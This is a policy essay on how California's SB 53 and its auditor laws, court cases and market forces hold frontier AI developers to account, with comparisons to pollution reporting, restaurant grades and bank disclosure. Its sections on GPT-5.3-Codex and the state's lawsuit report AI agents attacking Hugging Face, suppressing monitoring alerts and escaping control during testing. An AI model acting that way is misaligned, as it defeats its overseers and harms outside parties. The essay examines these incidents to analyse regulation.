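California has started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, calls that law's framework voluntary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state cannot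 expect industry to "grade its own homework", but companies may still assess themselves, despite the article's title.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must be on it. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before working on that audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

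The legislature weakened one of these protections before passing the bill. An earlier version, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there days later. A longer ban might discourage good people from becoming auditors in a field this small, but the enacted rule puts auditors' independence at risk.

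SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and on any funding that might affect their independence. An early version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to use them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Mondaq reports that under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

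A legal shield would have encouraged more companies to seek audits, but it would also have rewarded those that chose the most lenient auditor. Without it, a careful company can still use an audit to support its defence, but careless companies can skip the audit.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the registry forward to 2027. The order also gave the state until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether independent verifiers should work inside frontier companies and check their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. If legislators required such verifiers, California's system would be stricter than Illinois's, because a verifier present all year can notice things an annual visitor would miss.

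### Whistleblowers and the dispute over SB 53

Employees can sometimes reveal omissions that auditors would not know to look for. A member of a safety team may know that the company left a test that went badly out of its report. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. It protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists.

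Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for employees' disclosures. They must update the employee who made a disclosure every month on the investigation, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those the employee has accused. An employee who faces retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. According to Wilson Sonsini, the employee can also seek a court order against the company and recover legal fees.

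The dispute is about who counts as a "covered employee", which the law limits to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who runs the training cluster might know that the company had understated its compute but not be responsible for safety incidents. The definition also does not mention contractors, although outside testers may see some of the same evidence.

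SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower statute for employees its own protections don't cover, including their right to report violations of SB 53. The engineer could therefore still report an unlawful omission. But this clause refers only to violations, whereas a covered employee can report a serious danger even if the company has complied with every rule. Someone outside the safety team who saw a lawful but dangerous practice would have less certain protection.

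Illinois uses the same narrow definition and also preserves its general whistleblower law. California's SB 53 already contains the anonymous channel and monthly updates that Davis Wright Tremaine presents as Illinois's improvements on California. The Illinois law is weaker in one respect, because it expressly creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations. The firm reports that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

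### Does SB 53 disclose only intentions?

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argues that regulators need demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that the act, SB 53, "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale. Transparency, security and cooperation rate highest, at "partial". Accountability is only "vague", partly because the law requires no independent audit, and data stewardship and explainability are "absent".

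Some of these low scores reflect the choice of principles more than a failure of the law. For example, SB 53 scores lower partly because it has no rules on intellectual property in training data, which is unsurprising in a law about catastrophic risk.

The phrase "disclosure of intentions" also understates what the law does. A safety framework describes what a company intends to do, but the Attorney General can enforce it, and the law's other reports cover assessment results and past incidents. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

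The criticism is much stronger as a point about evidence. Suppose a company promises in its framework to repeat its biological weapons tests after every major update, then skips them once to meet a launch date. It has broken the law, and the Attorney General could sue. But its published summary might describe only the last tests it ran, and OES would have no reason to ask about the skipped ones. An auditor with access to the test records could quickly find the gap. In California, unless the company chose to hire an auditor, the case would probably depend on an employee willing to report the skipped tests.

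## Accountability: how a report leads to consequences

An employee who reports the skipped tests gives the Attorney General evidence, but the company still hasn't had to answer for anything. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was responding to the claim that the EU suffers from serious accountability deficits, but his definition also suits AI developers if the company is the actor and the recipient of its reports is the forum.

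A company that tells an agency how much compute it used has supplied information but has not justified its conduct, which the definition also requires. The definition requires only a risk of consequences, so a regulator that has never fined anyone can still hold companies to account. Bovens (2005) notes that actors often have to justify themselves after failures or incidents, and that a forum can be a "virtual entity" such as the general public. The public can form an opinion about a company, but it has no official who can write and demand an explanation.

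### Where each recipient falls short

| Step | Security agency (BIS, 2024 proposal) | Regulator (European Commission) | The public (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company explains itself | Answers questions in confidence | Must justify each release in a confidential Model Report, if it signed the Code | Publishes a framework and summaries, with redactions |
| The forum asks questions | Can demand answers | Can demand documents and test the model | Can ask, but the company need not reply |
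| The forum judges | Has no safety standard to apply | Applies the AI Act | Can judge whatever the company published |
| The company faces consequences | Only for refusing to answer | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | Bad publicity, unless the Attorney General sues |

BIS could have kept asking questions until it was satisfied, but it had no safety standard by which to judge the answers, so it could have held companies accountable for their reporting but not for their safety. A company could have told BIS that it had skipped its biological weapons tests and still have complied fully.

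California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) also cannot compel answers, so a company is fully accountable for an incident only if the Attorney General learns of it, from OES or from someone else.

The European Commission can take every step itself. The weakness is in a second relationship, in which the Commission has to explain how it uses its own powers. If officials read a poor Model Report and do nothing, the European Parliament and the public will not know that there was a reason to act. A company can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine, but it has no reason to challenge a decision not to fine it. The public knows about the Commission's first requests for information because journalists reported them and Virkkunen chose to discuss them.

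The public can judge quickly, and a company cannot easily influence all of its critics. But readers cannot compel the company to answer questions, and the company can sometimes subpoena them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, and to The Midas Project, a watchdog group, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. He called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk.

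OpenAI had this power because it was a party to a lawsuit. The advocacy groups cannot bring an equivalent lawsuit under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties.

### How publication makes a promise enforceable

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety framework usually risked little more than embarrassment. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a commitment in that framework is now a violation of the law.

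Making a materially false statement is a separate violation. For large developers, this includes statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The good-faith exception covers only statements that were also reasonable, so a company that honestly believed a false statement can still be in violation if it had no sensible basis for it.

The exception covers only statements, so a company that forgot to run a promised test would still have broken its framework. A court would probably treat this as less serious than deliberately skipping the test, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

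Publication also makes a case easier to prove. If the promise is on the company's website, the Attorney General doesn't need a subpoena to find it and only has to prove what the company did. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office claims "personal knowledge" of the company's public statements but makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but cannot vouch for them directly. Anyone else can also compare the promise with the company's conduct, if they can find out about the conduct. In the EU, where the full frameworks stay confidential, an outsider may not know that a company made a particular promise.

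### From publication to penalty

Suppose the company that skipped its tests has annual revenue of $20 billion. The case might proceed as follows.

1. On 1 March 2027 the company publishes a framework in which it promises to repeat its biological weapons tests after every major update and before release.
2. On 1 June it releases a major update without repeating them. Its transparency report summarises the tests on the previous version and states that the company has followed its framework.
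3. On 15 July a member of the safety team tells the Attorney General. SB 53 protects her from retaliation because assessing these risks is part of her job.
4. In August the Attorney General subpoenas the test records, which show that the last test took place in February.
5. The Attorney General sues for three violations: breaking the framework, making a false statement about compliance, and publishing a transparency report that does not meet the law's requirements.
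6. The court decides which violations the state has proved and sets a penalty for each, up to the limit of $1 million.

The company's best defence to the first claim may be that the update was not "major", especially if its framework does not define the word. On the second, it could argue that the manager who wrote the statement believed the tests had taken place. If she believed this because of records that later turned out to be wrong, the good-faith exception might protect the company. If she had never asked, her belief would be hard to call reasonable. The third claim is the weakest, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a company conducted, and the company did summarise an earlier one.

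If the state won all three claims, the penalty would be at most $3 million, which the company earns in less than an hour and a half. If skipping the tests had brought the launch forward by even a few days, the company might still have gained more than it would pay.

The total could be higher because SB 53 limits the penalty "per violation" without defining the term. If a court counted each day on which the company offered the untested model as a separate violation, the 45 days from 1 June to 15 July could cost the company up to $45 million. No court has ruled on this. Even with a penalty that large, the company might worry more about the lawsuit itself, because the state could demand internal emails and use them in open court.

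### Complaints about missing documents in 2025

In 2025 critics could already point out that a company had not published what it had led them to expect, but they had no state frontier AI law to invoke. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short document similar to a system card, only weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Some experts then complained that the card contained too little about safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

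Neither reply would settle the matter under SB 53. A company might try to fit an "experimental" release into the law's exception for outside testing, but that would be difficult if ordinary customers were using the model for their own work. A company also cannot decide what counts as a frontier model, because that depends on training compute.

A report with little detail could still be lawful, since SB 53 requires only summaries. The law therefore deals better with late documents than with uninformative ones.

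### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

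The Midas Project claimed that this level required safeguards OpenAI had not put in place. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had announced other protections, including safety training, automated monitoring and restrictions on who could use the most advanced capabilities. These mostly guard against people who misuse the model.

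OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

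The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Calvin wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

The dispute over wording matters more legally. If The Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke it no matter how little autonomy the model had. If OpenAI read it correctly, the case would depend on tests that outsiders could not fully repeat.

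OpenAI was free to publish the clarification anywhere if it only explained what the framework already meant. But if the clarification changed the meaning, it could count as a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework with a justification within 30 days. Without that requirement, a company could change its promises in the small print of a product release, where few people would look.

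The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's transparency laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a case about GPT-5.3-Codex since. Publication still had some effect, because a small watchdog group compared what OpenAI had promised with what it released, and OpenAI explained itself publicly within days. But the public does not know whether officials accepted OpenAI's explanation, rejected it or never examined it. Enforcement of California's published regime can therefore be as hard to see as the Commission's.

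### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state eventually sued OpenAI, but for different reasons. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. General laws may suit these facts better, because much of SB 53 applies only to risks of catastrophic harm, and misleading the public about testing can be unlawful without any such risk.

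The complaint relies partly on what OpenAI had published. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

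OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. A court could accept that OpenAI has been open since July and still find that its earlier assurances were misleading.

The dispute also shows the limits of the power to demand information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The state says OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI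 denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times.

Still, in response to the Attorney General's questions, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and this is now public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

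California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, far less than the maximum under SB 53. It would take at least 400 violations to cost one defendant $1 million. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more. SB 53's own penalty clause provides for neither.

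Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that the case could lead a judge to order better monitoring, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the two sides not settling before trial. The court has not yet ruled on any of the state's claims.

### The advantage of promising less

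A company's lawyers could draw the awkward lesson from these disputes that detailed promises and frank reports both give opponents material to use against the company. The legally safest framework is one that is hard to break. In the hypothetical case, small changes to the promise about biological weapons tests would make a large difference.

| What the company promises | What the Attorney General would have to prove |
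|---|---|
| To repeat the tests in the 30 days before every release | That the company released a model without testing it in that period |
| To repeat the tests after every major update | That the company did not repeat the tests and that the update was major |
| To repeat the tests when appropriate | That testing was appropriate, although the company judged that it was not |

Vague wording also makes a claim of compliance easier to defend as a reasonable statement made in good faith. OpenAI's use of the word "ambiguous" does not show that it wrote its framework with this defense in mind. The company published the framework before SB 53 took effect, when vague wording carried less legal risk and offered less legal benefit.

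A company can only be so vague, because the Attorney General can still challenge an empty framework in court and a vague one looks bad next to a rival's precise one. But the legislature removed the audits, so nobody has the job of checking how frameworks are drafted.

A company that has made a precise promise can withdraw it openly under the 30-day rule, but the law does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. A company might change its framework internally on Monday, skip a test on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. Claiming compliance during those weeks would be risky, because readers would still see the old promise.

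Anthropic openly changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both versions were public, so anyone could see what had changed.

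The rewrite came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law caused it. Anthropic had supported the law, and competition is at least as plausible an explanation, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. But SB 53 did make the old pledge riskier to leave in place. From 1 January 2026, a large developer that promised in its framework to pause and then carried on would have broken the law.

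Whether the change counts as a failure of accountability depends on what one expects from a published framework. Anthropic had to explain the change in public, and critics could judge its reasons, which they could not have done with a confidential filing. But the change was lawful, and critics could not make the company restore the pledge.

Legislators could require companies to keep their strictest promises, but companies would then have a strong reason not to make strict promises. Legislators could instead set a minimum standard for all companies, which would require the state to decide how much safety is enough. SB 53 leaves that decision to each company, so the Attorney General can enforce a promise only while the company keeps it in its framework.

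## Market discipline: whether customers, investors and insurers act on published reports

Californian officials cannot stop a company from weakening its safety promises, but its customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues count competition among the benefits of greater transparency. That benefit arises only if someone outside reads a company's published report, understands it, compares the company with its rivals, and then buys, funds or insures differently. The company must also notice, work out why and change its conduct.

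Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil call this chain the "action cycle" in *Full Disclosure*, their 2007 book on laws that use publicity to change behaviour. The cycle can fail at any step.

| Step | What can go wrong | Does it need comparable figures? |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes | The report is late, vague or wrong | No, but common rules for measuring have to apply from here |
| Someone reads and understands it | The reader lacks time or expertise | Partly, because a number means more next to a typical one |
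| The reader compares companies | Each company measures something different | Yes |
| The reader buys, funds or insures differently | No better supplier exists, or the risk falls on someone else | Yes for choosing between suppliers, no for deciding whether to buy at all |
| The company notices and works out why | Sales change for many reasons at once | No |
| The company changes its conduct | It improves the published figure and nothing else | Yes, or the improvement will not show in its next report |

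*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that third parties, such as environmental groups that rank polluters and consumer groups that rank airlines, often interpret disclosures for the public. The paper also warns that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or turn away patients who would worsen their figures.

Older disclosure laws show how often the whole chain holds.

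### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American factories that use or make more than a set amount of certain toxic substances have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The TRI does not limit releases, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

Investors seemed to react as soon as they saw the data. Economists measure such reactions with an event study, in which they estimate how a share would have moved given the rest of the market that day. The abnormal return is the share's actual movement minus that estimate. If a share would normally have risen by 0.5% but fell by 0.3%, its abnormal return is −0.8%. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found significant negative abnormal returns when the EPA first released TRI data in June 1989. Reporting companies lost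 an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is close to a complete action cycle, from publication to changed conduct, but it does not prove that the fall in share prices caused the cuts. A company with unexpectedly high emissions would have disappointed investors and also had the most room to improve.

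Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, challenged the finding on investors. Earlier studies had treated each company's abnormal return as independent evidence, but the EPA published all the companies' data on the same day. If other news hurt factory owners that day, hundreds of shares would have fallen for the same reason, and the result would have looked far more certain than it was. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction among petroleum companies. Her correction covers only one industry, so it weakens Hamilton's result without overturning it.

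Bui also found that refineries' toxic releases fell largely as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants, and that refineries in states with stricter rules on toxic substances had lower releases relative to their output. She concluded that the TRI probably worked mainly because state and local governments used the data to regulate. If she is right, publication helped more through officials than through investors.

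Evidence on ownership also suggests that share prices were only part of the explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that after the EPA added chemicals to the list, sites owned by private firms, which have no public share price to protect, improved faster than others. Cohen, who also worked on the 1997 study, reported in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) that states where more people belonged to environmental groups had larger reductions. He added that securities analysts had little use for the data, partly because its format did not help them value companies.

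Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Factories report their own releases, and Bui describes the data as almost impossible for the public to verify. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA monitors and found that the monitors did not always show a similar drop when factories reported large ones. That check was possible because the TRI covers physical releases that others can measure. Outsiders have no comparable way to check reports about an AI model that only its developer can use.

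### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades are much closer to what a hurried customer needs. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without posting the results where diners could see them. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and in January 1998 the county began issuing letter grades. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the grades in the window.

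Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results to sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.

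Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for illnesses usually caught from food. They compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and used other digestive illnesses as a further control. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illnesses by 20%.

This became one of the most influential results in the study of disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about adopting grades and found that officials and commentators had cited the result in 61% of them. They could reproduce the 20% figure from the original data, but it did not hold when they added more years. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history before grading began. Hospital admissions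 in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the grade cards were introduced.

The researchers then ran the original analysis on nearby counties that had not changed their grading rules. It produced almost the same "effect" there, which is strong evidence that the method was measuring the end of the outbreak.

In a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They conceded that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that grading might have influenced neighbouring counties too. Such an influence is possible, but it cannot explain the part of the fall that came before 1998.

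Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers reacted still stands, but the evidence that their reaction made anyone healthier is much weaker. The same problem could easily arise in AI, where a company might earn a better published score without its models becoming any safer.

Much of the customers' response probably came from the design of the card. A diner sees the grade just before choosing where to eat, can compare it with the one next door, and has a personal interest in avoiding food poisoning. Even a small change in presentation can matter. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further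 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to receive another warning.

Restaurant grades are more credible than TRI data because inspectors, not the restaurants, award them, but they are not perfectly reliable. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, cites research showing grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

### Banks: publication alongside confidential supervision

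Bank regulation is a closer parallel to AI because it uses confidential and published reporting together. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, has three pillars. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank's risks, largely in private. Pillar 3 requires each bank to publish figures on its capital and risks so that investors and other banks can judge it.

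These readers should be ideally placed to act on published reports, because they are experts, have money at stake, and can compare banks by a single number, the capital ratio. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets has a ratio of 10%.

The adjustment for risk makes banks' capital ratios hard to compare. Large banks often use their own models to decide how risky a loan is, so two banks with identical loans can publish different ratios. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which wrote the capital rules, estimated that these differences could move a 10% ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction at some outlier banks, though by no more than one point at most banks. A reader could not tell whether a bank with a 12% ratio was safer than one with 10% or had only made more favorable assumptions.

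Banks published a great deal under Pillar 3, but the Committee later accepted that it had failed to reveal their main risks early enough before the financial crisis of 2007–09, or to let readers compare banks properly. Its revised rules of 2015 therefore made more of the disclosures follow fixed templates, so that readers would get the same kinds of information from every bank.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows how confidential and published information can fail at the same time. The bank's accounts for the end of 2022 showed that bonds it planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. Most depositors did not react until the bank announced a large loss on other bonds in March. They then withdrew $42 billion in a day.

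A review by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings from the Fed when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors did not know about them because such warnings are confidential. If the Fed had published them, depositors might have put pressure on the bank sooner, but they might also have started the run sooner, since market discipline can destroy a company before it has time to fix its problems.

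### Comparing AI models on safety

A business choosing between two AI models can often compare their capabilities using scores on the same public benchmark. Comparing their safety is much harder, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds. Two developers' published figures may be accurate and still be useless for comparison, much like the capital ratios of two banks that use different risk models.

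Two equally capable models can also have very different published success rates on dangerous tasks if one company allows more attempts at each task. Buyers who preferred the lower rate would reward the company that tested less thoroughly. Such comparisons would be worse than none, because they would give careful developers a reason to test less for dangers.

Published test results can also attract customers. A security company that wants help finding software flaws might buy a model because of the same test result that worries a safety researcher. Because dangerous abilities are often useful, customers will not always push developers to reduce them.

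Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Transparency Policies*, a policy brief based on their research, that transparency is unlikely to work when people disagree about how to measure improvement. They contrast car safety, where a five-star rating summarises the risk of a rollover crash, with drinking water reports, which lack comparable measures. AI safety reporting currently looks more like the drinking water reports. A system card can be very long and still not give buyers a single figure they can compare with a competitor's.

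The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares developers only on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The 2025 edition also included new questions and companies, so the drop does not mean that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading AI companies, scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have no incentive to lead. This weak form of market discipline might keep a company off the bottom of a ranking, but the "race to the top" needs a reward for being first, and IBM's score has not made it the leading supplier of AI models.

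### Signs of a reaction

Direct evidence that buyers choose AI models based on safety disclosures is hard to find. If they did, we would expect some to have left OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the available revenue figures show no sign of this. The Business Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed people, reported on 29 September that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

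These figures are unaudited and may not measure the same thing. Annualised revenue scales a recent period up to a full year, so it can rise quickly after a popular launch. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The figures also cannot show what revenue would have been without the attack. Some customers may have stayed because they had signed long contracts, and others may have decided that an incident during testing had little to do with the product they use.

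Investors seem to have been equally calm. Bloomberg reported at the end of September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The higher figure is only an asking price, though, and investors may believe that the incidents were serious but that growth matters more.

Hamilton's event study would be hard to repeat for the incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the news broke in July. For a listed company such as Alphabet or Meta, a safety disclosure about one model would have to be dramatic to stand out among everything else that moves the share price that day. The clearest effect on investors may come when the private developers list their shares and have to describe their main risks to investors, who can sue over misleading statements. These disclosures, however, cover risks to the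 company's value, not to the public.

Insurers seem the most likely to act on published reports because their business depends on telling good risks from bad. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. An exclusion applies equally to customers of careful and careless developers, so it gives them no reason to choose the safer model.

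Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London backed policies from Armilla, a start-up, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Armilla does its own assessment instead of relying on the developer's published account. This gives some support to the idea that insurance can reward quality, but it also suggests that published reports are not yet good enough for insurers to rely on.

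### When the harm falls on outsiders

The most serious objection to market discipline is that buyers have little reason to pay for other people's safety, and better reports would not change that. A diner who ignores a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window risks their own health, but a company that uses an AI model to answer emails will probably not be the victim if someone else uses the same model to make a biological weapon.

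Suppose a bank is choosing between two models. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion, and the second has half that chance but costs the bank $200,000 a year more. If everyone used the second model, society's expected losses would fall by $5 million a year. If the bank bore 0.1% of the damage, its share of that saving would be $5,000 a year. The bank would pay forty times that amount to switch, and other customers would still be using the first model.

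Bui makes a similar point about factories. A food label describes what the buyer will eat, but a factory's toxic releases usually don't affect the quality of its products, so only customers who prefer "green" goods for their own sake have a reason to react. An AI model's catastrophic risks are like the factory's releases, while its reliability and its tendency to leak customers' data are like the information on a food label, because they affect the buyer directly. Market discipline should therefore work better on reliability and data leaks than on catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of reports under SB 53.

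Fung and colleagues also caution that disclosure protects people unevenly, because some act on the information and others do not. Congress could have dealt with lead in petrol by labelling the pumps and letting drivers choose. It banned leaded petrol instead, because it would not accept that children in some communities would go on breathing more lead than others. The problem is worse for a catastrophe that kills people who never chose any AI model.

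One reply from supporters of disclosure is that companies fear for their reputations even when their customers are safe. Cohen reviewed studies of oil spills, chemical spills and environmental prosecutions and found that share prices usually fell after the bad news. But several studies suggested that the fall only matched the fines, clean-up bills and other costs that investors expected the company to pay, with no further loss for damage to its reputation. Cohen considered the question unsettled. If those studies are right, the reputational damage from a bad safety report will cost an AI company little unless someone can also impose fines or other costs on it.

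Liability is a stronger reply for that reason. If courts make developers pay for harm to outsiders, investors have to take that harm into account, and a published report helps them estimate how much a developer may owe. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer of the bank's first model were worth $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt it and leave most of the damage unpaid. The developer would face an expected cost of about $2 million a year for a risk with an expected cost to society of $10 million a year. Courts would also need proof that the model helped to cause the disaster, which could be hard to get if the attacker also used other tools.

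Employees may care about people outside the company even when they have no financial reason to. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their pollution before the press and public had reacted to the first TRI figures, which suggests that managers did not wait for customers to complain. AI developers compete for a small pool of specialists, and a researcher choosing between employers can compare their safety frameworks without a common score. But staff may own shares that are worth more if the company moves quickly, and the people most worried about safety may leave, which would reduce the pressure from inside.

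Insurance could make developers pay for the risk of a rare disaster through regular premiums. Higher premiums for weak safeguards would give them a reason to fix the weaknesses before anything went wrong. But one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers rely on most policyholders not claiming at the same time. They would probably cap their cover well below the cost of a catastrophe, so premiums would reflect only the part they had agreed to pay. Those premiums might still be enough to make developers adopt basic security measures, something customers have not yet got them to do.

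### Why confidential filings do not move markets

Customers, investors and insurers cannot act on a report that stays in an official's files. The best evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which inspected restaurants both before and after it introduced hygiene grades. Officials knew which kitchens were dirty in both periods, but restaurants' revenue began to follow the inspection scores only when diners could see them.

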